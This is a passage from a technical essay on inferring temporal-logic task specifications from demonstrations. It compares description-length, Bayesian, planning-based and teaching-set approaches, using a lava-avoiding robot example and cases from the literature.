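The most persistent rival is G ¬l, "never touch lava", which doesn't require the robot to go anywhere. It ranks ahead of the other three formulas in the table from the second demonstration until the intended formula overtakes it at the 52nd.

Only eight traces of length 3 avoid lava, and all but ∅ ∅ ∅ reach the goal. Adding "and reach the goal" to the rule excludes that one trace and makes each demonstration 8/7 times as probable, which saves 0.19 bits per demonstration. The addition takes three nodes, ∧, F and g, or 10 bits, so it takes 52 demonstrations to offset them.

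Even then, the odds favour the intended formula by only about 1.04 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 75 demonstrations. By the 52nd demonstration, all seven acceptable traces will almost certainly have appeared. No formula with fewer than six nodes accepts exactly those seven, so once G ¬l becomes less probable than the intended formula, no shorter formula remains more probable.

Longer traces make the problem worse. Of the 1,024 lava-free traces with ten moments, 1,023 reach the goal, so the intended formula would need about 7,070 demonstrations to give a shorter total description than G ¬l. Reaching the goal might be the whole purpose of the task to the person, but including that clause barely shortens the encoding of each demonstration because nearly every lava-free sequence satisfies it by chance.

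That follows from counting all sequences equally. On a real floor, a robot that wandered at random while avoiding lava might reach the goal in one run out of a hundred. If so, the goal clause would make each demonstration 100 times as probable, and two demonstrations would be enough. The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on what we assume a demonstrator who didn't care about the goal would do.

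A single trace ∅ ∅ ∅ with a negative label would rule out G ¬l. Having no negative examples can therefore be a large disadvantage, even when the data term works as it should.

When there are negative traces, the code also needs an assumption about where they come from. Neider and Gavran left open how to choose among equally small formulas, such as F g and X g when ∅ {g} is positive and ∅ ∅ is negative. If only the positive trace depends on the task, the two-part code is shorter for X g, which accepts 8 of the 16 traces of length 2, than for F g, which accepts 12. But if the source also draws the negative trace evenly from those the formula rejects, the code is shorter for F g, with 5.6 bits for the data against 6. The code breaks the tie, but which formula it selects depends on an assumption that the two traces don't test.

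### Limiting size instead of pricing it

Roy and colleagues solve the tautology problem without a probability model. The user sets a maximum size n. The learner looks for a formula of size at most n that accepts every demonstration and is as restrictive as possible, meaning no other such formula accepts a strictly smaller set of traces.

The learner starts from "true" and searches for another formula within the limit. If the new formula accepts a strict subset of the traces the current one accepts, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the learner finds a trace that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects, and adds it as a negative example to steer the search. The learner stops when no candidate remains.

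The size limit n is essential because without it, the most restrictive formula accepts only the demonstrations. Minimising size errs towards accepting too many traces, while minimising the set of accepted traces errs towards accepting too few, and n determines the balance. In a two-part code, the balance depends on the number of bits needed to encode a node and the number of demonstrations.

With n = 6, this method can't return F g, G ¬l or (¬l) U g once it has seen a demonstration of the lava task, because F g ∧ G ¬l is within the limit and stricter than all of them. But it may not return the intended formula either. If the only demonstration is ∅ ∅ {g}, the six-node formula G(F g ∧ ¬l) also fits, and it is stricter still because it requires the robot to be at the goal at the last moment. A demonstration such as ∅ {g} ∅ would rule it out.

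Roy and colleagues acknowledge that, as E. Mark Gold showed in 1967, no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the exact rule from positive examples alone for classes that include these temporal formulas. Gold's result allows the examples to arrive in any order and with any frequency. The calculation with 52 demonstrations avoids this limit by assuming that the source draws acceptable traces evenly, so the longer a trace goes unseen, the less likely it is to be acceptable. If the source doesn't draw them evenly, the conclusion may be wrong.

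### Demonstrators who plan and repeat themselves

People plan, prefer some routes to others, and often do the same thing again, so their executions are not a uniform sample of the acceptable ones.

Repetition alone can make this method choose the wrong formula. Suppose a demonstrator has one favourite route and shows ∅ ∅ {g} eight times. The formula F g ∧ G ¬l ∧ ¬(g ∨ X g) adds a requirement that the robot not be at the goal at the first or second moment. Its 12 nodes take 39.9 bits to encode, and the demonstrations add no bits because the formula accepts only that one trace of length 3. The intended formula now takes 42.4 bits in total, so the method rejects it. This happens because the calculation treats the eight demonstrations as independent evidence, even though they all reflect the same habit.

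A better likelihood would describe how demonstrators behave when they have a task in mind. Three methods are attempts at this, and only some of them also reward short formulas.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrator with someone who acts at random. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond some known facts. Here the known facts are how the world responds to actions and how often the demonstrator succeeds. If the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability p and random actions satisfy it with probability q, then the probability of a demonstration is its probability under random actions, multiplied by

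- p/q if the demonstration satisfies φ,
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Drawing demonstrations evenly from the acceptable traces is a special case. If random actions produce all 64 lava traces equally often, then q is 7/64 for the intended formula. With p = 1, each acceptable trace has probability (1/64) ÷ (7/64) = 1/7. On a real floor, q depends on the layout, so reaching a goal is much stronger evidence that the person intended it when random actions rarely reach it.

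This method doesn't reward short formulas. Its prior rules out formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, and treats the rest alike. When the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one is stricter, the stricter one never scores lower. If the candidates included every temporal formula, the highest-scoring one could be just a description of the demonstrations, so the choice of candidates has to prevent overfitting.

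In their experiment there were 930 candidates, which they generated from a small grammar. A robot on a grid already had the rule "reach a recharge tile and never touch lava". A person gave five demonstrations of an additional rule, that a robot that gets wet must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The method returned exactly that rule:

H((recharge ∧ O water) → (¬water S dry)).

The formula has ten nodes. The search took about 95 seconds and computed the random success rate for 172 formulas, about 18 per cent of the candidates. This is good evidence that a likelihood can pick out a fairly long formula from a few positive demonstrations, although the grammar already contained the right rule and the robot had the other half of the task from the start.

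### Adding a planner and a price for size

The 2017 likelihood depends on whether a demonstration succeeds, but gives no special weight to a detour. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of planning instead. For each candidate task, a planner computes how probable each action would be for an agent pursuing that task. The agent favours actions that make success more likely, but sometimes takes others. The "surprise" of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability under this model.

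The method looks for a task that minimises

size + θ × surprise,

where θ sets the weight of the demonstrations and equals 1 in the experiments. This is a two-part code, and it does reward short descriptions. The descriptions are of automata rather than temporal formulas, and the size is the length of an encoding of an automaton's states and transitions.

A demonstration in the same kind of grid world illustrates the planner's role. After wind pushes the agent into water, it goes to a drying tile first instead of taking a direct path to the recharge tile. This detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, so the learner guesses that the direct path is unacceptable, labels it negative, and looks for a small automaton that fits the guessed labels. It repeats these steps, sometimes returning to earlier candidates, and keeps the task with the lowest total.

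The planner thus generates negative examples that nobody labelled. They are only guesses, but they address the tautology problem, because an agent that accepted every outcome would have no reason to make the detour.

In one experiment, the learner received two complete demonstrations and no prior rules. In another, it received one incomplete demonstration, along with rules to recharge and avoid lava. Both times it inferred that the agent has to dry off between water and recharging, and it found automata with lower total description lengths than a search that tried automata in order of size did. When given the rules, it found a probable task in fewer than six steps.

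However, the automata it found differed from the true one on some sequences, partly because the layout and the 15-step planning limit made those sequences indistinguishable. The experiments also ignored blank tiles and merged repeated colours, and these simplifications contributed to the result along with the size term and the planner.

### A prior that favours more clauses

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the formulas to three templates, which they base on the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. A formula is a conjunction of clauses of these kinds:

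- something always holds, such as G ¬l;
- a subtask eventually happens if its condition holds, such as F g;
- one subtask must not happen until another has.

The prior includes each candidate clause of the first two kinds independently with probability 0.8. Including a clause is therefore four times as probable as leaving it out, the opposite of a penalty on size. (For the third kind, the prior generates a random set of ordering constraints.)

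The likelihood is also higher for formulas with more clauses, if the demonstration satisfies them. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and an execution satisfies the formula only if all are true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the demonstration's relative probability. They derive this from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's "size principle", under which narrower hypotheses that still fit get more weight.

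In the lava task, with G ¬l and F g as the only candidate clauses, these settings put the intended formula ahead of G ¬l by 4 to 1 before any demonstration and 8 to 1 after the first. The ten-symbol code needed 52 demonstrations to put it ahead. The demonstrations are the same, so the difference comes from the assumptions. These settings favor extra clauses and use an estimate that each one halves the possibilities, while the ten-symbol code favors formulas with few nodes and uses a count showing that the goal clause removes only one trace in eight.

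Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same credit. In a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, it gave more probability to simple, uninformative formulas, and the clause-counting likelihood inferred the full task better. This is a milder form of the tautology problem, and the comparison supports rewarding restrictive formulas when a learner has only positive examples.

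Across the simulated tasks and a real table-setting task, the inferred formulas were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones, measured by the share of clauses in common. For table setting, the researchers recorded 71 demonstrations. One prior on orderings always placed the true formula among the five most probable. With another prior, which tends to produce longer sequences, the learner added an extra rule that the fork had to go down before the spoon when it used all 71 demonstrations.

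Nobody had asked for that rule, but 67 of the 71 demonstrations happened to follow it. Under the settings used, each violation cancelled the support of about four compliant demonstrations, so the four violations cancelled about 16 of the 67. A prior with a large enough penalty per clause would have excluded the rule, though it might also have excluded real requirements.

| Method | Prior | Does it reward short formulas? |
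|---|---|---|
| Ten-symbol code, even draws | Ten times less probable per node | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues (2022) | None, only a maximum size | Only through the limit |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) | Equal, if the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions | No |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) | Less probable as the automaton's encoding gets longer | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues (2019) | Each "always" or "eventually" clause has probability 0.8 | No, it favours more clauses |

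The 2017 method and the table-setting experiment show that a learner can infer a task well without preferring short formulas, if someone has chosen a suitable set of candidates. They don't show that size is useless when the candidates are all temporal formulas, because neither covers that case.

Likelihood can't distinguish between two tasks that lead to the same behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a task that forbids a kind of tile in a world that has none. Likelihood also can't distinguish (¬l) U g from F g ∧ G ¬l when every recording stops at a lava-free goal. Each demonstration then takes the same number of bits to encode under both formulas, so the shorter one stays 100 times as probable after any number of demonstrations.

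## When the examples force the smallest formula to be the intended one

Random traces and everyday demonstrations may never include the one execution on which two formulas disagree. Someone who chooses the examples deliberately can include it, and then the learner is certain to recover the intended formula, not just likely to. As ten Cate, Fisman, Ohayon and Sestic (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, explain, a set of examples can be sufficient in two senses:

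- A set of labelled traces **uniquely characterises** a formula within a hypothesis class if the formula fits the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it. Learning theorists also call this a teaching set.
- A **characteristic sample** belongs to a formula and a particular learner. Given these traces, the learner returns a formula equivalent to the target, and it still does so after any number of further correctly labelled traces.

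A uniquely characterising set works for every learner that returns a formula in the class that fits the examples, whereas a characteristic sample may work for one learner and fail for another.

The first two lava examples show the difference between a characteristic sample and a unique characterisation. With ∅ ∅ {g} positive and ∅ ∅ ∅ negative, F g is the only consistent formula with one or two nodes, so every smallest-formula learner returns it. Adding more traces labelled according to F g can't rule it out, so the two traces are a characteristic sample for F g. They don't uniquely characterise it, because X X g also fits.

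Adding {l} ∅ {g} as a negative example produces a characteristic sample for (¬l) U g. The person in the example wanted F g ∧ G ¬l, but the three traces were those a good teacher of (¬l) U g would have chosen. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that if a learner has characteristic samples for two inequivalent formulas, at least one of the samples contains a trace on which the formulas disagree. The three lava traces contain no such trace, so every characteristic sample for the intended formula must include one, such as ∅ {g} {l}.

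### Why unique characterisation usually fails

However many traces a person adds to a sample, they can't separate F g from every formula of the form "g within n steps", which is g ∨ X g ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ g, where Xⁿ stands for n X's in a row. For any particular n, a trace of n + 1 empty moments followed by {g} separates the two formulas. But if the longest trace in the sample has N moments, F g and "g within N steps" agree on every trace in the sample, so both fit.

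No finite set of labelled traces uniquely characterises F g ∧ G ¬l, or any other formula, among all temporal formulas over finite traces with the usual eight operators. For any formula that fits the examples, we can write another that also fits them but gives the opposite verdict on a single trace outside the sample.

Smaller languages sometimes escape. Ten Cate and colleagues classify every selection from U, F, X, ∧, ∨, ¬, "true", "false" and a "strictly later" version of F that ignores the present moment. For two or more propositions, they find that finite sets are enough only if all the selected symbols appear together in one of six lists:

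| Symbols allowed | Why a finite set is enough |
|---|---|
| Strictly later, X, ∧, true | One positive trace limits how far ahead a rival can look |
| F, strictly later, X, true | The same |
| F, ∨, true, false | The language has only finitely many meanings |
| F, ¬, true, false | The same |
| X, ¬ | Each formula is a chain of next-steps ending in one proposition or its negation |
| Strictly later, ¬ | Each formula reduces to a similar chain |

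The language with X and ∧ gives a simple case in which the examples force the intended formula. Suppose the target is g ∧ X g, "at the goal for the first two moments". The positive trace {g} {g} rules out every formula that mentions l or refers to a moment after the second, which leaves only g, X g and g ∧ X g. The negative trace {g} ∅ then rules out g, and ∅ {g} rules out X g. If the language also has ∨, these three traces are no longer enough, because (g ∧ X g) ∨ l fits them too.

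The general proof for the first list works the same way. If the target looks n steps ahead, the teacher shows a positive trace of n + 1 moments, with every proposition true at every moment. A formula without negation can be false on this trace only if it looks past the end. The remaining formulas have finitely many meanings, and the teacher can rule out the wrong ones with one trace each.

In the language with F and ∧, some targets have no finite set of examples that rules out every rival. Let c mean that the robot is carrying a parcel, and let the target be F(g ∧ c), "at some moment it is at the goal with the parcel". Its rivals are F(g ∧ F(c ∧ F(g ∧ …))), with any number of layers. A single moment with both g and c satisfies all of them. On a trace without such a moment, a rival needs a separate moment for each layer. A rival with more layers than the longest trace has moments therefore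 fits every label. Ten Cate and colleagues take this example from *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022).

The classification also excludes every language that contains U, but the proof for U on its own has a gap. The proof compares (p U q) U r with a series of rivals, and a negative label on the two-moment trace {p} {r} removes all but the shortest of them. The exclusion of U alone is false when there are only two propositions, g and l, because every formula built from them with U is equivalent to g, l, g U l or l U g, and a finite set of examples can tell these four apart. This exception does not help a learner that has all eight operators.

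### Labelling patterns instead of traces

Infinite traces can't rule out "g within n steps" for every n when the intended formula is F g, because each positive trace reaches the goal after a finite number of steps, and a large enough n covers them all. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore consider examples such as a trace with infinitely many empty moments followed by one more, in which the robot is at the goal. This trace satisfies F g but not "g within n steps" for any n.

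A person can't record such an execution, but can label a pattern. For example, labelling "any number of empty moments, then the goal" as positive covers infinitely many finite traces and rules out every time limit. Ten Cate and colleagues call these patterns schematic examples. They prove that finitely many are enough for the language with "strictly later", ∧, ∨, "true" and "false". They believe that the full language needs more, but they haven't proved it.

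The lava task happens to be an easy case. Three patterns characterise it in any language:

- The robot is at the goal at some moment and never on lava: positive.
- The robot is on lava at some moment: negative.
- The robot is never at the goal: negative.

Every finite trace matches at least one of the three patterns, so their labels determine how every trace is classified. But anyone who writes down these patterns has more or less written the formula.

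### Teaching a smallest-formula learner

For a smallest-formula learner, the teacher only has to rule out the formulas that come before the target in the learner's order. If the target is F g, the examples don't need to exclude "g within one step", because that is g ∨ X g, which has four nodes, while F g has two.

Put all formulas in a fixed order, by size and then alphabetically within each size, and let the learner return the first one that fits. Then every formula in the language has a characteristic sample:

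1. There are finitely many formulas of each size, so only finitely many come before the target.
2. For each earlier formula that isn't equivalent to the target, the teacher picks a trace on which the two disagree and labels it as the target would.
3. Each of these earlier formulas now contradicts a label, while the target fits them all. The learner therefore returns the target or an earlier formula equivalent to it.
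4. Further correct labels can't make a rejected formula fit again, and they can't rule out the target or its equivalents. The answer stays the same.

Gold introduced this enumeration argument in 1967, and ten Cate and colleagues use it to prove that the full language has characteristic samples over finite traces.

If the teacher doesn't know how the learner breaks ties, she can also rule out every formula that is the same size as the target's shortest version but not equivalent to it. The sample then works for any learner that returns a smallest consistent formula, including Neider and Gavran's. This guarantee doesn't extend to the faster tools that may return a larger formula.

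The argument doesn't assume that people's tasks are short, so it avoids the main difficulty with using simplicity as evidence. But it doesn't favour simplicity either, because it works for any order in which each formula has finitely many predecessors, even one unrelated to simplicity. Ordering by size just means that the examples have few other formulas to rule out when the task is short.

A large sample isn't necessarily a characteristic one. Angluin, Fisman and Shoval (2022) point out in *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata* that a learner can still return a wrong answer on arbitrarily large samples that lack the required examples. A random sample big enough to guarantee a low error rate may lack them if the execution that matters is rare.

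### How many traces, and how long

The enumeration argument needs at most one trace for each earlier formula, and the number of formulas grows exponentially with size. For the intended lava formula, that means up to about 20,000 traces. In practice, one trace usually rules out many formulas. There are 378 formulas over g and l with up to four nodes, not counting constants, and the three lava examples ruled out all of them except (¬l) U g.

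Much smaller samples are always possible for a different learner. Ten Cate and colleagues cite Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, for characteristic samples with only polynomially many examples. The learner behind this result labels each new trace by majority vote among the remaining candidate formulas. Whenever the majority is wrong, the correct label eliminates at least half of the candidates. Starting with the 20,090 formulas of up to six nodes, the learner can be wrong at most 14 times.

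To get a characteristic sample from this, the learner can go through all traces in a fixed order and accept the majority vote on each one unless the sample contradicts it. The learner eliminates a candidate only if it voted with the majority on a trace where the sample corrected the vote. The teacher then has to supply only the corrections, at most 14 traces, and any other correct labels match what the learner already assumed.

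Learning from so few examples takes a lot of computing time. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that strategies with this kind of error limit need doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^(cm)) steps for the m-th prediction. The result also doesn't show that polynomially many traces are enough for a smallest-formula learner.

Even a sample with few traces can be long, because each trace may have to be long. For example, n propositions can serve as the digits of a binary number, and the target formula can require that number to count up from zero, one step at a time, until every digit is 1. The formula's size grows only polynomially with n, but every trace that satisfies it has at least 2ⁿ moments. A characteristic sample must include a positive trace, because otherwise the learner can return the constant "false", which has one node. When n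 is 10, that positive trace has at least 1,024 moments.

Ten Cate and colleagues also give an upper limit on the total length of a characteristic sample. They convert the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, convert that into a deterministic one, and take a characteristic sample for the result. For deterministic automata on finite traces, the length of such a sample is only polynomial in the number of states. But each conversion can increase the size exponentially, so the limit is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. They derive this limit for infinite traces, and show that some formulas need a deterministic automaton of that size.

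That sample is for a learner that returns automata. The enumeration argument gives a better bound for a learner that returns the smallest formula. It is a standard result that if two formulas of size up to n disagree on any trace, they disagree on one whose length is at most exponential in n. For a fixed set of propositions, the argument needs at most exponentially many such traces, so their total length is also at most exponential in n.

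A teacher who knows the target can at least compute the sample, because programs can check whether two temporal formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a trace on which they differ. This isn't true of every kind of hypothesis. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes a class in which every member has a characteristic sample of size at most two, but no algorithm can construct these samples for the whole class.

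### Teachers who know the learner's preferences

Xu, Chen and Topcu (2020), in *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences*, study how a teacher should choose demonstration traces. Their learner ranks formulas by a preference function and adopts a top-ranked formula among those the demonstrations haven't ruled out. A learner that picks the smallest formula is one such learner, with a preference for smaller formulas. Teaching is complete when the target ranks strictly above every other remaining formula.

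Xu and colleagues use a greedy teacher because choosing the fewest traces is hard. At each step, it searches for the trace that removes the most formulas ranked at least as high as the target. They prove that, for a fixed ranking, this takes at most log K + 1 times the smallest possible number of traces, where K is the number of formulas ranked at least that high. For the lava task, K is at most 20,090, so with natural logarithms the greedy teacher would need at most about 11 times the minimum.

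Even the greedy choice is slow if the teacher tries every possible trace. Xu and colleagues instead express the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem over whole numbers. With traces of up to ten moments, solving it took 5.3 seconds, while exhaustive search hadn't finished after 300 minutes. In their tests with a learner that had no preferences, the method needed 78 per cent fewer demonstrations than a greedy teacher that considered only a random selection of traces.

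They also show why a smallest-formula learner needs negative examples. Positive demonstrations can teach a target formula only if it doesn't imply another formula that is no larger than itself. F g ∧ G ¬l implies F g, G ¬l and "true", which are all smaller, so positive demonstrations alone can never teach F g ∧ G ¬l.

A learner with the opposite preference can do without negatives. In one experiment, the learner preferred the stronger of two formulas with the same temporal operator, and teaching it with positive demonstrations alone cost at most 20 per cent more than teaching it with both kinds. (The paper also says that this learner preferred F-formulas to G-formulas. That would break the paper's own condition, since "always a" implies "eventually a", so the order was presumably the reverse.)

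These experiments used simulated learners and at most 270 candidate formulas, each requiring a number to be below some value, either always or at least once, within a time limit. The teacher was a program that had the target formula and the full list of candidates. A person with a task in mind has no formula for it and no list of the shorter formulas that might be mistaken for it.

On the lava task, she would have to realise that ∅ {g} {l} needs a negative label to rule out (¬l) U g. She would then have to notice that the five-node formula (G ¬l) U g still fits, but lets a robot that starts at the goal walk onto lava afterwards. Ruling out this formula takes another negative trace, such as {g} {l}. Someone who can foresee these mistakes could probably write F g ∧ G ¬l herself. Roy and Huang's learner finds the distinguishing traces for her, and she supplies the labels.

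She may also need traces that nobody can record. If every recording stops when the robot reaches the goal, the sample can include a trace with lava after the goal only if she writes it by hand or a program proposes it.

The teacher also has to know which language the learner uses. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) assumes that teacher and learner have the same preference function, and notes that earlier models of preference-based teaching do too. The ranking of temporal formulas by size depends on which operators are available and how size is measured. A software update that adds one operator, such as "avoiding", can therefore change which task an old set of examples teaches.

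## Short formulas that fit an accident of the examples

A learner that returns the smallest formula that fits the examples misses the intended task whenever some wrong formula fits every label and is shorter than every formula equivalent to the intended one. If the shortest wrong formula that fits is the same length as the shortest correct one, the result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The examples determine whether a wrong formula fits, while the operators and the size measure determine whether it is shorter than the intended one. Changing the syntax can therefore sometimes correct the answer, but here the language is fixed at the usual eight operators and size is counted in tree nodes, so only the examples can vary. A wrong formula usually fits because of an incidental regularity in them, such as every good run starting in the same place or no bad run containing a particular mistake.

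### Six examples for the lava task

After three examples, the learner returned (¬l) U g, which fit because lava happened to appear only before the goal. The person rules this formula out by adding a fourth execution, ∅ {g} {l}, as a negative example.

No formula with four or fewer nodes fits all four labels. At size 5 there are four that do, with three different meanings:

- (¬l) U (G g) requires the robot to stay off lava until some moment from which it is at the goal to the very end.
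- G((¬l) U g) requires the robot to finish at the goal, and allows lava only at moments when the robot is also at the goal.
- (G ¬l) U g and (¬F l) U g are equivalent. They accept an execution if the robot starts at the goal, or if it reaches the goal later and never touches lava at all.

The formulas (¬l) U (G g) and G((¬l) U g) both fit because the only positive trace ends as soon as the robot reaches the goal, so it doesn't distinguish reaching the goal from finishing there. The person labels ∅ {g} ∅ as positive, which rules out both formulas because the robot is not at the goal at the end.

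The formula (G ¬l) U g still fits the five traces. A formula a U b is true whenever b is true at the first moment, whatever a is, so a robot that starts at the goal could spend the rest of the run on lava and still satisfy (G ¬l) U g. None of the five traces begins at the goal, so none of them tests this case. The person adds {g} {l} ∅ as a negative example, which rules out (G ¬l) U g, the last remaining formula of size 5.

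| Trace | Label | (¬l) U g | (¬l) U (G g) | (G ¬l) U g | F g ∧ G ¬l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ {g} | positive | true | true | true | true |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ | negative | false | false | false | false |
| {l} ∅ {g} | negative | false | false | false | false |
| ∅ {g} {l} | negative | true | false | false | false |
| ∅ {g} ∅ | positive | true | false | true | true |
| {g} {l} ∅ | negative | true | false | true | false |

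The intended formula F g ∧ G ¬l, at size 6, is among the smallest consistent ones only once there are six examples. X F g ∧ G ¬l, with seven nodes, also agrees with all six labels, but it would reject a robot that starts at the goal, leaves and never returns. The sample still has no positive trace that starts at the goal. This accident does no harm because the formula that relies on it happens to be one node longer than the intended one.

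Roy and Huang describe a similar near-miss in their delivery example, where the target is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). At one point their learner's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which is two nodes shorter and fits every label so far. It allows the robot to pick up a second object before delivering the first, but no labelled trace has yet shown this followed by a delivery. The learner then shows the user a trace with a pickup, another pickup and a delivery, and the user rejects it. A fixed file of recordings would have included a trace like this only by luck.

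### How many coincidences to expect

Wrong formulas can fit the examples by chance. For a rough estimate of how often this happens, suppose each wrong formula matches each label independently with probability one half. After m labels, a fraction 1/2^m of the wrong formulas should still fit.

There are 1,111,110 strings of up to six symbols from the ten-symbol alphabet. Up to about 1,085 of them would still fit after ten labels. It takes 21 labels to bring the expected number below one.

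That count overstates the number of rivals, because most of the strings aren't formulas. Of the 20,090 that are, about 20 would be expected to fit ten labels, and 15 labels would bring the expected number below one. Only 2,682 formulas, those with five nodes or fewer, are smaller than the intended one. Between two and three of those would be expected to fit ten labels, and 12 labels would bring the expected number below one.

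Longer targets and larger vocabularies require more labels. Raha and colleagues note that in the language they study, the number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each extra node, so each node requires nearly three more coin-toss labels. For six nodes, the number of labels calculated from the string count rises from 21 with two propositions to 41 with 100.

By this estimate, six labels should leave about 42 formulas shorter than the intended one, but the six lava examples leave none. The person chose each new trace to contradict the current answer, and a trace chosen that way rules out far more than half of the remaining formulas. Traces that nobody chose tend to rule out far fewer than half, because a formula's labels aren't random.

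The rival formulas that are hardest to rule out are closely related to the intended one. G ¬l, "never touch lava", is half the length of the intended formula, and the two disagree on only one of the 64 traces with three moments, ∅ ∅ ∅. If someone picks ten of the 64 at random, with repeats allowed, and labels them correctly, G ¬l has an 85 per cent chance of fitting all ten labels. A formula that agreed with the intended one on half the traces would have about a 0.1 per cent chance. For traces of ten moments, G ¬l differs from the intended formula on one trace in 1,048,576.

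Unbalanced labels also make coincidences more common. The intended formula accepts only seven of the 64 traces, so ten traces chosen at random are all negative 31 per cent of the time. The three-node formula G X g then fits, because it is false on every finite trace. It requires every moment to have a next one, and the last moment has none.

This is also why the Occam bound required 339 traces for the same task, when about 21 would eliminate rival formulas that labeled traces as if by coin toss. The bound has to cover formulas that are wrong on just over 5% of traces.

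Many wrong formulas are also true and false on the same traces. Ten traces allow only 1,024 patterns of true and false, so the 20,090 formulas average nearly 20 per pattern. Formulas with the same pattern either all fit the examples or all fail to. This doesn't change the expected number of wrong formulas that fit, but it means that they come in groups, so one sample can leave none and another can leave many.

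Some learners use these groups to save time. Neider and Roy describe a tool by Valizadeh and colleagues that keeps only one formula from each group that behaves the same on the sample. This works if the goal is to find any formula that fits. But formulas that agree on the sample can disagree everywhere else. If the intended formula behaves the same on the sample as a shorter one, the tool can discard the intended formula before anyone compares the two.

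### Short answers that nobody wanted

Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. One positive trace goes from A to B and stays there. One negative trace goes from B to R and stays there. The developer wants to keep the robot from getting stuck in R, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner may return A ∧ X G B, which means "start in A and then stay in B".

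An even shorter formula, the single proposition A, fits because the good run starts in A and the bad one doesn't. No other one-node formula over the three regions fits, so a learner that minimises size would return "the robot starts in A", which doesn't mention the dangerous region or anything that happens later.

One good run that starts in B would rule out this formula. More runs don't help when the accident is built into the system, as in the mutual-exclusion program, where every run starts at the same line. Requiring the formula to begin with G doesn't solve the problem there either. Zhang and colleagues note that a learner with that template may return "process 0 always gets back to its first line eventually", which is true of normal runs but has nothing to do with the two processes sharing a resource.

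In Neider and Roy's survey, an example meant to illustrate the order of events has a similar problem. The positive trace is {p} {p} {q} {p} {r} {p} and the negative one is {p} {p} {r} {p} {q}. Scarlet, the tool they are describing, extracts F(q ∧ F r), "q happens, and r happens then or later". This is the natural reading, and it has five nodes. Several formulas with three nodes fit as well:

- X X q: q is true at the third moment.
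- p U q: p holds until q happens.
- F G p: p is true at the last moment.

F G p fits only because the positive trace has an extra {p} at the end. Scarlet doesn't guarantee the smallest formula, which helps here because it searches for formulas that describe the order of events and so finds the one a reader would expect. The same problem occurred in the first section's office robot example, where "in the office at the fifth moment" was chosen over the rule about offices and containers.

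Fahim and colleagues report wrong answers from an experiment. Their seven-node rule for an air-conditioning system is G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), meaning that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In one test, an existing learner returned X hot, "the room is hot at the second moment". In three of four tests, their own method returned the four-node formula G(AC → occupied), which they acknowledge reverses the direction of the rule.

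They still consider the reversed rule closer to the intended behaviour than the existing learner's answers, because it relates the air conditioning to occupancy. But a system that never switches on the air conditioning satisfies the reversed rule, so someone who used it as a specification would lose the only thing the original rule required the system to do.

Fahim and colleagues deliberately corrupted the traces and allowed the learners to misclassify up to a quarter of them, so the experiment isn't a clean test of minimality. Under these conditions, a short formula can more easily qualify by coincidence, and the true rule may no longer match the traces especially well.

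Sometimes it isn't obvious which of two short formulas is the accident. Zhang and colleagues model a voting machine, inspired by a fraud case in Kentucky in which officials changed people's votes. In the negative trace, a voter leaves before confirming, and a corrupt official enters the booth, goes back and picks another candidate. Their tool lists formulas of the form G a, where a has no temporal operators, and two in the list stand out:

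- G(selectCandidate → voterInBooth): anyone selecting a candidate does so with the voter in the booth.
- G(officialInBooth → enterPwd): the official is in the booth only at the password stage.

The rule about selecting a candidate and the rule about the official both have four nodes, so size gives no reason to prefer either. The first matches the main safety property that experts had written for this machine, and the second captures a stricter requirement that they had left implicit. A learner that stopped at one formula would not have shown the analyst the other.

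### Explaining a leader election

The best-known success of smallest-formula learning also depends on what the traces leave out. Neider and Gavran used their learner to explain odd behaviour in Apache ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of computers. The computers, or nodes, elect a leader as follows:

1. Every node has a unique ID and starts by proposing itself.
2. A node that hears from a candidate with a higher ID drops its own claim and supports that candidate.
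3. When a node learns that a candidate has a majority, it waits a fixed time for new messages and then commits to that candidate. It never changes its mind afterwards.

Messages can arrive late, so nodes can end up committed to different leaders. Neider and Gavran point out that this isn't a bug in the wider system, because a leader without enough support can't do anything. They took one schedule of messages that ends in disagreement and one that ends in agreement, each with three nodes. A schedule fixes the order of only some events, so it allows many complete orderings, called linearisations. They generated 20 linearisations of each schedule and labelled the ones that end in disagreement as positive, because they wanted to explain those runs.

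The traces used 12 propositions. Nine of them, recv(i, j), record that node j has received a message from node i. The other three, comm(i), record that node i has committed to a leader. The learner returned

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1),

which means that node 1 committed before it received a message from node 2. Neider and Gavran say that this is exactly the difference between the two schedules, and that it hints at the reason for the disagreement.

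It is a good explanation, and it has the same four-node shape as (¬l) U g. That shape was wrong for the lava task because the person also cared about what happened after the goal. Here, "until" is the right operator because anything that reaches node 1 after it commits no longer affects its choice.

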